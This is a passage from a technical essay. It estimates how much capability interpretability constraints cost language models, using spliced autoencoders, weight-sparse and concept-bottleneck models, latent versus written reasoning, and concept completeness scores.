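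The spliced Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205 nats, slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B at 3.190. It therefore retains just under a fifth of its compute, and this conclusion requires no fitted curve. For the other models, the losses of neighbouring sizes give a range, provided that the gain from each further e-fold of compute keeps shrinking, as the scaling law implies:

| Model | Intact loss | Rise from the splice | Share of compute retained |
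|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 64–80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 46–74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 18–19% |

Loss rises only one and a half times as much for Pythia-6.9B as for Pythia-160M, but the larger model retains a far smaller share of its compute, mostly because the reference curve flattens. If its loss rose by only 0.159 nats, Pythia-6.9B would still retain only about a third of its compute. The same flattening would affect the fixed penalty that Madsen and colleagues report.

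These figures don't show that larger Pythia models depend more on concepts without names, because every autoencoder had 64 active latents, which restricts a large model's activations more tightly than a small one's. The losses also come from only 256 sequences per model and one training run of each autoencoder. Small improvements to the autoencoder also change the figures. When Delisle and Tan passed the largest direction of variation around the autoencoder, the loss of the spliced Pythia-6.9B fell to 3.180 nats, and its share rose to about 22%.

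The compute-equivalent gap is harder to estimate for other model families. The spliced Gemma-2-9B still has a lower loss (2.965 nats) than the intact Gemma-2-2B (3.107 nats), but two sizes with different training are too few for a reliable slope.

Researchers can also measure r by training constrained and ordinary models from scratch until their losses match, then dividing the ordinary model's compute by the constrained model's. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the computation easier to trace. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with comparable capability, so r was between 0.1% and 1%.

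Part of that multiple comes from hardware and training methods rather than from limits on what a sparse model can represent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest that better handling of dead neurons and software designed for sparse weights would reduce it, though they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute.

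Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, report a much smaller cost for a different constraint. Their model has to pass the input of every MLP through a sparse code, in which only a few entries of a large fixed dictionary are active. They estimate that it costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar capability, which puts r at 7 to 12%. Two overheads multiply to give the total:

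| Size | Extra training tokens | Extra time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters | 9.4× | 1.47× | 13.8× |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8.1× |

The compute multiple's decline with model size looks encouraging, and it would be larger if the losses had been matched exactly. The small constrained model's final loss was 0.023 nats higher than its ordinary counterpart's and the large one's was 0.020 nats lower, so exact matching would raise the small model's multiple and lower the large one's. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The large ordinary model was also trained on only 3 billion tokens for its 1.3 billion parameters. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text might have reached the same loss with less compute, in which case the multiple relative to the best unconstrained model is higher than 8.

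Both designs constrain the form of the computation but let training determine the concepts, so neither multiple measures how much extra compute a model would need if people chose its concepts.

### Parameters and inference compute

The same calculation works with resources other than training compute. To measure the share of parameters retained, a researcher fits loss against model size for models trained on the same data and finds the size at which an unconstrained model matches the constrained model's loss. In the Pythia family, this share is about the same as the share of compute. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and if data grows in proportion to size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Retaining 10% of the compute would then mean retaining about 32% of the parameters, so researchers must state which resource they are measuring.

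Inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer, is the natural unit for measuring the gap caused by constraints on reasoning. Many language models work through a problem in words before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. People can read these steps, but the model must express each one as text. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes vectors from one step to the next. The compute-equivalent gap from requiring written reasoning is the compute per answer with written reasoning divided by the compute per answer with latent reasoning, at equal accuracy.

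Several papers come close to measuring the compute-equivalent gap. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the latent method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of written reasoning in a 3-billion-parameter model. It completed the thinking phase 2.5 times as fast and the whole answer 2.1 times as fast. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. Two earlier methods reached 94% at 2.0 times the speed and 91% at 3.9 times the speed.

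The latent models were slightly less accurate than the models that reasoned in writing, so these ratios do not compare compute at equal accuracy. Giving written reasoning less compute, until its accuracy fell to the same level, would reduce its apparent disadvantage. A proper comparison needs a curve of accuracy against inference compute for each kind of reasoning.

Speed is also a poor measure of compute, because a latent method can process many positions at once, while written reasoning produces tokens one at a time. In the looped-transformer experiments, increasing the number of latent positions from 6 to 300 added only 30 milliseconds to the thinking phase.

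Token counts can also mislead in the other direction. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that replaced about 2,840 reasoning tokens per case with 10 latent ones. Recommendation quality was similar, slightly lower on one measure and slightly higher on another. Reasoning tokens fell by a factor of about 284, but inference cost fell by 71%, a factor of about 3.5.

The gap varies with the task and can be negative. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that written reasoning did better on GSM8K arithmetic, while latent reasoning did better on problems that require exploring several paths, scoring 97.0%. The requirement to use words appears to have helped on the arithmetic.

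Lower inference compute also doesn't imply that the latent steps contain anything people lack words for. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) translated latent steps into the model's output vocabulary and often found the expected written solution there. In those cases, readable reasoning takes more compute mostly because the model has to write the steps out, rather than because it lacks concepts. Measuring these two effects separately would require a comparison with a model that uses the same human concepts internally but doesn't have to write them down.

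## Training matched models with and without the constraint

Splicing tests a constraint on a network that never trained under it. Alternatively, one can train two families of models that differ only in the constraint, at the same series of compute budgets, and fit a curve of loss against compute to each family. The offset between the curves is the capability cost at the budgets tested. The curves' slopes and the losses they level off at are evidence about the capability cost for larger models.

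Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, trained matched models with and without the constraint and concluded that the constraint reduces capability by a small, fixed amount. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, mainly because information in the constrained models could bypass the named concepts.

### What parallel lines mean

Scaling plots usually show the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute. If the floor is negligible, the unconstrained family follows L = a·C^(−α), which is a straight line on these axes with slope −α. If the constrained family follows L = b·C^(−α), with the same α and a larger constant b, its line is parallel and higher by ln(b/a).

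To find the share of compute retained, r, set the two losses equal:

a·(r·C)^(−α) = b·C^(−α), so r = (a/b)^(1/α).

C cancels out, so the constrained family needs the same multiple of compute at every scale. This multiple can be large even when the lines are close together. With α = 0.06, r is 72% if the constrained loss is 2% higher at every budget, and 44% if it is 5% higher.

If the constrained family has a different exponent, β, the same steps give

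r = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

When the slopes of the two lines differ, the capability cost changes with compute, because r rises if the constrained line is steeper and falls if it is shallower.

Parallel loss curves imply a constant compute factor only where they are also straight, and curves bend as they approach a loss floor. In an invented example, the unconstrained family has a floor of 1.8 nats and an exponent of 0.15 above it, and the constrained loss is always 2% higher, so the vertical gap between the curves is constant on a log scale. But r falls from 72% when the unconstrained loss is 3.0 nats to 50% when it is 2.2, because the same percentage reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute near the floor.

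### The Guide Labs experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models, two autoregressive and two diffusion. The autoregressive models predict the next token, while the diffusion models learn to fill in masked tokens and here work through the text in blocks of 64. Each type had a plain family and a family with a concept module between the transformer and the output layer.

The module draws on a fixed library of 33,732 named concepts, ranging from broad themes such as politics to narrow topics such as ranked-choice ballot counting. The researchers built the library by having a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouping and naming the tags automatically. A smaller model labelled each training passage with the concepts it contained. In a check on 100 concepts, people who saw only a concept's characteristic words judged it recognisable 55% of the time and incoherent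 17% of the time. In a blind comparison on 34 of the concepts, people rated the automatic names slightly higher than names written by other people.

The module splits the transformer's final activation into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, or residual channel. The named part is a weighted sum of one learned vector per concept. The unnamed part is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. Extra loss terms train the model to detect the labelled concepts, keep the named and unnamed parts from duplicating each other, and keep the remainder small. The researchers also randomly deleted some of the remainder during training to reduce the model's reliance on it.

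Each family had four compute budgets, ranging from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations for the plain families and from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 for the concept families. At each budget, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six model sizes, giving smaller models more text to keep total compute about the same. They fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best loss for that budget. They then fitted a power law to the four best losses to get the loss exponent. To get the floor, they fitted all the runs separately, with terms for model size and amount of text.

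| Family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, plain | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Autoregressive, concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion, plain | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion, concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

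Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and that the performance penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. They note that both concept families improve with compute at least as fast as their plain counterparts, and attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed library, which hinders small models most. They also used the small concept models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with the concept module. They predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. A power law without a floor would have predicted 2.25.

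### Do the fits show a fixed cost?

The exponents in the table differ within each pair, and their 90% intervals don't overlap, although Madsen and colleagues describe the result as "the same slope and a small constant gap" in a summary on the company's website. If the autoregressive exponents held at larger scales, r would grow in proportion to C^(1/6), or about 3.2-fold for every thousandfold increase in compute. For the diffusion models, it would grow about 12-fold. Eventually r would pass 100%, and the constrained models would outperform the unconstrained ones.

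The researchers don't believe that either. They say the concept families' exponents are probably steeper than the true long-run rate, because the library is the same size in every model. The module makes up about 89% of a model's parameters when the transformer has 10 million parameters, but only 4% when it has 8 billion. Small concept models therefore do worse than they would with a library suited to their size, and part of the apparent improvement with scale comes from the module's shrinking share of the parameters.

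Under the study's compute formula, the module uses 24% of the computation in a model with a 200-million-parameter transformer and 9% in one with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer. Suppose the best model grew from the first size to the second across the concept family's budgets, which is close to the growth the fits imply. If the module's only effect were to use compute, it would steepen the exponent by roughly 0.003, compared with the actual difference of 0.010 for autoregressive models.

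Small models may also learn poorly from a library far larger than they can use, which would explain some of the rest. Another possible cause is the concept labels, which come from language models that other companies trained. The compute budgets don't include that training. Like Koh and colleagues' x-ray networks, the constrained models had information that the plain ones lacked. Training plain models to also predict the same labels would have shown how much the labels helped, but the experiment didn't do this.

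These effects all make the capability cost appear to shrink, so they could hide a slow increase. The fitted slopes don't show whether the long-run cost is constant, falling or rising.

The floors are no more informative. Taken literally, they imply that a concept model with enough compute could reach a loss 0.66 nats lower than any plain autoregressive model could. That can't be right, because a plain transformer can compute anything that the same transformer computes with the module attached and the remainder included. The runs probably lie too far from the floors to locate them. The intervals are wide, and the two autoregressive ones overlap slightly. For diffusion models, the floor also depends on how researchers average the loss over masking levels. Four reasonable methods put the plain diffusion family's floor anywhere from 1.9 to 3.4 nats and its exponent from −0.071 to −0.039. Madsen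 and colleagues used the same method for both members of the pair, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't locate either floor.

The compute range is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude they describe. The listed budgets span a factor of about 50 across all the families, and the plain and concept budgets overlap only between 10^19 and 10^20. Each exponent is estimated from four points.

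The prediction for Steerling-8B extends the range of the experiment, since that model used about 250 times the compute of the largest budget tested. The prediction was within 0.11 nats, a reasonable success for such a long extrapolation. But it compares concept models only with another concept model, because there was no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the constraint. The result can therefore show that the loss of constrained models is predictable, but not how much the constraint reduces capability.

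The 0.11-nat gap is equivalent to a substantial amount of compute at Steerling's scale. The fits imply a loss of about 3.3 nats at the largest small-scale budget and 2.61 at Steerling's. A curve through those points with the fitted floor reaches Steerling's actual loss of 2.72 at roughly a third of its compute. The gap may be unrelated to concepts, because Steerling trained on a different mixture of text from the small-scale models and, for most of its training, with a different masking schedule.

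### The residual channel

The more basic problem is that the residual channel lets the output layer of a finished model receive the original activation unchanged. The three parts always sum to that activation, so this would happen even if the concept vectors were random. The experiment therefore measures how much capability the model loses from the training terms and random deletions, which push the transformer to represent information through concepts.

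Madsen and colleagues also tested a stricter version, training a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer and no remainder, so that the output layer received only named and unnamed concepts. Its loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, accuracy fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its above-chance accuracy. The researchers say they kept the remainder because they are uncertain how this penalty would compound at larger scale. A test of the constraint needs to measure whether the penalty grows, but the scaling experiment does not.

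The size of the penalty is hard to interpret, however, because some of it may come from a choice made to save memory. The design builds all the unnamed concept vectors from 256 shared directions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the unnamed part can vary along only a ninth of them and the named concepts must supply the rest. In a separate test that kept the remainder, giving the unnamed concepts unrestricted vectors raised the concept module's share of the output from about 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the limit of 256 directions does push information into the remainder.

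An earlier design gives this explanation some support. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a module with no residual channel, in which each unnamed concept has its own vector. They trained three sizes of autoregressive and diffusion models, with and without the module, and compared their average accuracy on five benchmarks. The curves for each pair nearly overlapped, and the scaling lines were close to parallel. They called the cost a "fixed tax". But with far more unnamed concepts than dimensions, a model can reproduce almost any activation from unnamed concepts alone, so these concepts can serve as a residual channel.

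There is also evidence that larger models depend less on the remainder. Guide Labs reports in the release announcement for its 8-billion-parameter model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is encouraging because the model was only partly trained for that change. However, loss can rise considerably with little change in benchmark accuracy, and the unnamed concepts were still in place. None of these experiments removes both the remainder and the unnamed concepts, which would be necessary to make a model work only through named concepts.

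### Steerling-8B and its interpretability scores

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Three models that used about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B averaged 48.2% (Meta's LLaMA2 7B), 49.3% (DeepSeek 7B) and 61.8% (LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model). The models differ in data and training methods as well as in the constraint, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on capability. It does show that a model with a concept module can be useful at this size.

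Madsen and colleagues also tracked four interpretability scores, all of which improved with compute in both concept families:

| Score | What it measures | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the output from named and unnamed concepts | 0.876 |
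| Known concept alignment | Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 |

Concept contribution is the score closest to the question of cost. The output layer gives each possible token a number called a logit, and each of the three parts of the activation adds to it or subtracts from it. The score is

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|),

averaged over predictions. It counts unnamed concepts as fully as named ones, so a model that ignored every named concept could still score 100%.

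Another problem is that the score uses absolute values, so it counts contributions that cancel out. Suppose the named part adds 5 to a logit, the unnamed part subtracts 5, and the remainder adds 1. The score is 10/11, or 91%, although the whole net effect comes from the remainder.

The score may not approach 1 even as models scale. When Madsen and colleagues fitted it to compute alone, the diffusion family's curve rose towards 1. When they fitted it to model size and training text separately, which explained much more of the variation, the curve levelled off at 0.864, with a 90% interval of 0.852 to 0.882. On that fit, the remainder would still account for about an eighth of the output at any scale. Steerling-8B scored 0.876, within the interval, but later instruction training raised its score to 0.893, just above it.

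The concept loss looks impressive mainly because any one passage contains very few of the concepts. If each passage contained 10 of the 33,732 concepts, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.003. A better measure is how often the model ranks a passage that contains a concept above one that doesn't, which the company puts at 96.2%. That suggests the model recognises most of the labelled concepts.

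A model can recognise a concept without using it. A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Steering experiments answer part of this objection. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the activations and had another language model rate how strongly the resulting text expressed that concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, and to 1.25 after further training that included steering. Before this further training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any strength. The vectors can therefore influence the output, but the model's ordinary predictions may still depend mostly on other things.

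Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) separated the effects of model size and training text. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the named and unnamed parts apart, while more text mainly improved the match between names and words. The company presents these results as evidence against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. That is fair for the fixed library of 33,732 concepts, but a larger model could use those concepts better and also learn more that lies outside them. These scores would then improve even though a strict constraint would reduce the model's capability more.

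### Protein models and weight-sparse transformers

Other paired studies are smaller or compare different things. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. The models used 718 concepts, such as a protein's molecular weight or biological function. Like the Guide Labs models, they had an open path for information the concepts missed.

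They trained the bottleneck at four sizes and tested it on 10,000 antibodies. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so lower is better:

| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| Concepts as inputs | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Concepts as inputs and training targets | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
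| ESM2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |

The paper concludes that the bottleneck causes no significant drop in performance. At 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the only comparison is with ESM2, a separate public model. The models in the second and third rows are better matches because they were trained on the same sequences and concepts, but they exist only at the two smaller sizes.

The bottleneck model is 0.06 nats better than the models with concepts as inputs at 24 million parameters, but 0.20 nats worse at 150 million. Compared with the models that also had concepts as training targets, it is 0.05 nats worse at the smaller size and 0.16 nats worse at the larger. Both comparisons suggest that the gap grows with size, but they are weak evidence because they cover only two sizes and the rival models received some true concept values during the test, an advantage that may itself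 vary with size. The bottleneck model also stopped improving between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, but we can't tell whether the concepts were responsible without matched models at those sizes.

Gao and colleagues reversed the comparison in their work on weight-sparse transformers. They matched a sparse and an ordinary model on loss and measured how much easier the sparse one was to understand. For each of 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of the model's units and the connections between them) that could do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they removed only the units in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depended on those units.

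Gao and colleagues also made the models larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, and both loss and circuit size improved. This shows that larger sparse models offer a better trade between capability and interpretability than smaller ones. It doesn't show whether sparse models are catching up with ordinary ones, which also improve as they grow. Answering that would require the compute multiple at several model sizes, and the reported range of 100 to 1,000 doesn't show how the multiple changes with size.

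Small circuits are easier to study, but they needn't correspond to concepts people have. Gao and colleagues worked out three by hand, each taking a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have their own explanation. Size remains the main limit, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it was still difficult in November 2026 to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

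### What a decisive comparison would need

To enforce the constraint, the output layer should receive only named concepts, with no remainder or unnamed concepts, and the concept scores should be coarse enough to limit leakage. Such a model might perform badly, but the drop in performance would at least reflect the restriction to human concepts.

Two more families of models would help explain that capability loss. The first would be an ordinary model that also learns to predict the concept labels, which would show how much the labels themselves help. The second would have a bottleneck of the same size whose units have no assigned meaning. Comparing it with the named bottleneck would measure the capability lost by using human concepts, and comparing it with the ordinary model would measure the loss from having any bottleneck.

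All the families should have the same budgets, and the smallest models should be large enough that the concept module takes up little of their compute. Researchers should also tune each family separately. Madsen and colleagues used one peak learning rate for every model, but the best rate may depend on model size and on the constraint.

The vocabulary could stay fixed or grow with the model. Keeping it fixed tests whether the concepts people have now remain enough for more capable models, while letting it grow tests whether people can add names fast enough to keep up. As models become more capable, the capability lost to the constraint could stay constant with a growing vocabulary but rise with a fixed one.

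Researchers could first fit both families with a single shared floor, since they train on the same text, and then check whether a higher floor for the constrained family fits clearly better. If it does, the compute multiple must grow. Random scatter is probably a smaller obstacle than these design choices. If the exponents had errors like those in the autoregressive fits, r would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 across a thousandfold range of compute. However, those errors reflect scatter around the fitted curves, so researchers would also need to repeat training runs to measure how much the results vary between them.

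The last step would be to predict the gap for a much larger pair and then train both models. Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and a plain twin would have needed a similar amount. Training a pair with 10^22 operations per model would take far less, roughly 24,000 GPU-hours each if training were equally efficient. That is still about 100 times the largest compute budget used for a plain model in the Guide Labs experiment.

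## Concept completeness scores

A completeness score measures how much of a classifier's above-chance accuracy survives when a decoder sees only concept scores. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined it as

completeness = (A_concepts − chance) / (A_model − chance),

where A_model is the network's accuracy, A_concepts is the best accuracy any decoder can reach from the concept scores alone, and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose there are ten classes, so chance is 10%. If the network is right 90% of the time and the decoder 82%, the score is 72/80, or 0.90.

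The completeness score has the same form as the fraction of loss recovered, with random guessing in place of the ablated model. But its decoder is trained to produce the correct answer, whereas a sparse autoencoder is usually trained to reconstruct the activation. Concepts that score 1 keep enough information to match the original network's accuracy, much like a sufficient statistic.

### Computing the score

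Each concept is a direction in the activation space of one layer. The researcher divides the input into parts, such as patches of an image or runs of ten words in a review. For each part, the inner product of the activation with each direction measures how strongly that concept is present. Yeh and colleagues set products below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the concept is absent. They then scale each part's vector of scores to unit length.

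A decoder turns these scores back into an activation, which the network's remaining layers, kept frozen, turn into an answer. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units as the decoder. They train it to make the frozen layers give the correct label, then measure accuracy on held-out data. The completeness score is defined using the best possible decoder, so a trained one tends to underestimate it.

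They keep the later layers because the score then depends on the network under study, and because training only a decoder takes less compute. The first reason weakens as the decoder becomes more flexible, because a flexible enough decoder could compute the answer itself and output any activation that the frozen layers map to that answer. With the best possible decoder, the later layers affect the score only if they can never output some answers.

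### The XOR example

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for the score with a network that computes XOR. The input is a row of m independent coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Each flip is a concept. With all m flips, a decoder can always compute the output, so the score is 1. With one flip missing, its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, so the score is 0. For example, if the first two of three flips are 1 and 0, the output is 1 when the last flip is 0 and 0 when it is 1.

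Yet every flip is as important as a concept can be, since changing any one of them always changes the output. A list of concepts can therefore be incomplete even when each concept on it is important. Yeh and colleagues make this criticism of TCAV, an earlier method that scores a concept by how often a small step in its direction raises the network's output for a given class. Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from enough to predict the output. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between necessity, which it associates with TCAV, and sufficiency, which it associates with completeness.

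How much the score drops when one concept is left out thus depends on which others are in the vocabulary. Removing any single flip loses the whole score, so the separate losses add up to m rather than 1. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values from game theory to divide the score fairly. These average a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added, so each flip gets 1/m.

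### True labels, model outputs and bottleneck models

The original formula counts the decoder's answer as right if it matches the true label, so a decoder can score 1 while often disagreeing with the network. If both are 90% accurate but never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 20% of inputs. The score can exceed 1 if the decoder is more accurate than the network.

Feng and colleagues replace the true label with the network's own output. They point out that whether applicants repaid their loans is irrelevant to how their professions influenced a model's lending decisions. The network always agrees with itself, so the formula becomes

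(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

If chance is 10%, the decoder that disagreed on 20% of inputs now scores 70/90, or 0.78. Using true labels brings the score closer to a measure of capability, while using the network's outputs tests whether the concepts capture what the network computes, including its mistakes. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues also describe a variant that leaves the network out and measures whether the concepts are enough for the task itself.

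Completeness scores differ from the accuracy gap of a concept bottleneck model. A completeness score describes a trained network that can still use anything in its activations, while a bottleneck model is trained to answer through its concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird networks reached 80.1% accuracy with the joint bottleneck and 82.5% with the standard model. Putting these accuracies into the completeness formula gives 0.97, but that score also reflects a separately trained encoder and its concept labels. On the x-rays, a bottleneck trained with such labels on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard network.

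*AnyBottle* (2026) plots how the accuracy gap between a bottleneck and its unconstrained teacher network changes with the number of concepts. Its bottleneck closed the gap on all six image datasets. On five of them, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier that used the same sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The number of concepts matters because even a bottleneck with meaningless concepts can close the gap if it has enough of them.

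### A closed form for one binary concept

With a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, nobody has to train a decoder. Write both the concept c and the output h as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Feng and colleagues prove that the best decoder's agreement with the network is

½ + ½ · ( |E[h | c = 1]| · P(c = 1) + |E[h | c = −1]| · P(c = −1) ),

where E[h | c = 1] is the average output when the concept is present. The proof is short. For each value of the concept, the best decoder gives the network's more common answer, and it is right with probability (1 + |average output|)/2.

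Suppose 20% of pictures contain stripes, and the network classifies 90% of those and 5% of the rest as "zebra". If "zebra" counts as +1 and any other output as −1, the average output is 0.8 for pictures with stripes and −0.9 for the rest. The best guess based on stripes alone then agrees with the network on ½ + ½ · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.8) = 94% of pictures. Chance agreement is 50%, so the completeness score is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

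That score is too high. The network outputs "zebra" for only 22% of pictures, so a decoder that always output "not a zebra" would match it 78% of the time and score 0.56. Using 78% as the baseline instead of 50% lowers the original score to 16/22, or 0.73. When some classes are much more common than others, the rate of the most common answer is a better baseline than random guessing.

The same reasoning works for several binary concepts, with one majority answer for each combination of values. But the number of combinations doubles with every added concept, so researchers soon need a trained decoder again.

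### Published scores

Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that together scored 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Two of the concepts consisted mostly of negative phrases and two mostly of positive ones. Since random guessing would be 50% accurate, a score of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8% from the concepts alone. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, they used 53 concepts and reported scores above 0.9 over a wide range of training settings.

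*CEBaB* (2022) used the same kind of decoder on several language models that classify restaurant reviews. Four concepts chosen by people (ambiance, food, service and noise) scored above 0.9 for every model. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) computed scores for birds and other animals while adding concepts in order of importance, which gives a curve instead of a single number.

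Some papers use the name "concept completeness" for a different quantity. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules or discussion threads. They grouped activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the cluster. Their score is the tree's accuracy, which averaged 0.753 over seven datasets, with a maximum of 1. It isn't corrected for chance, so useless concepts would still score about 0.5 on a balanced two-class task.

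### Stronger decoders

A more flexible decoder can raise the score without any change to the concepts. In the version that leaves out the network, for example, the concepts could be two coin flips and the label their XOR. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, for a score of 0.5, while a small two-layer network can get all four right and score 1.

Completeness is defined by the information in the concepts, so a stronger decoder gives a closer estimate of it. But published scores come from particular decoders, and comparing two scores makes sense only if their decoders are similar. A very flexible decoder may also do so much of the computation that the concepts no longer explain the answer to a person.

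### Arbitrary directions

With enough concepts, meaningless ones can score 1. If an activation has d dimensions, then d random directions give d independent equations, which a decoder can solve to recover the activation exactly. *VLG-CBM* (2024) includes a theorem about approximating a linear function of the activation from random concepts. The expected squared error falls linearly as their number grows and reaches zero at d. (Yeh and colleagues' thresholding discards some information, so their version of the score may need more directions.)

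A decoder can recover an activation from its projections onto far fewer random directions than the activation has dimensions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) assume that the activations lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Each activation then depends on only m unknown numbers, so its projections onto m random directions almost always determine it. The decoder solves for those numbers, rebuilds the activation and applies the original classifier.

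*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only scores for random concepts. As the number of concepts grew, accuracy approached the 99% that a similar network reached from the raw pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than random bottlenecks of the same size.

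Researchers also used pictures of shapes with known colours and textures to test whether concepts meant what their names suggested. They trained a classifier on the concept values, then replaced it with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
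| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP, an image-and-text model | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier adapted to whatever the concept values encoded, so its accuracy hid their errors. Random errors did little harm, and the correct rule still scored 98% with 25% random noise in the true labels. The damage came from systematic errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water.

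Yeh and colleagues' method for finding concepts rewards coherence as well as completeness, which they did not propose as a measure of meaning. They suggest that a high completeness score for concepts people can't make sense of may be evidence that the network relies on things that are hard to explain. In their test, 15 shapes appeared in the pictures but only five affected the labels, and users recognised all five from the concepts the method found.

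Later tests on text were less favourable. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) measured how often evaluators could pick out an example that didn't belong to a concept. They succeeded 43 to 85% of the time with concepts from Yeh and colleagues' method and 70 to 90% with concepts from a newer one.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers built on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B. They class completeness as a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well concepts preserve the information in a model's activations. They asked other language models to predict each classifier's answers from explanations based on its concepts. Singular value decomposition, which captures as much of the activations' variation as possible in a few directions, did well on several standard metrics, but its explanations ranked last, below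 giving no explanation. Overall, methods that scored better on faithfulness still tended to produce more useful explanations.

A useful control would be to compute the score for an equal number of random directions. If the named concepts score only slightly higher than the random directions, a high score is no evidence that the names matter.

### Coarse and fine classes

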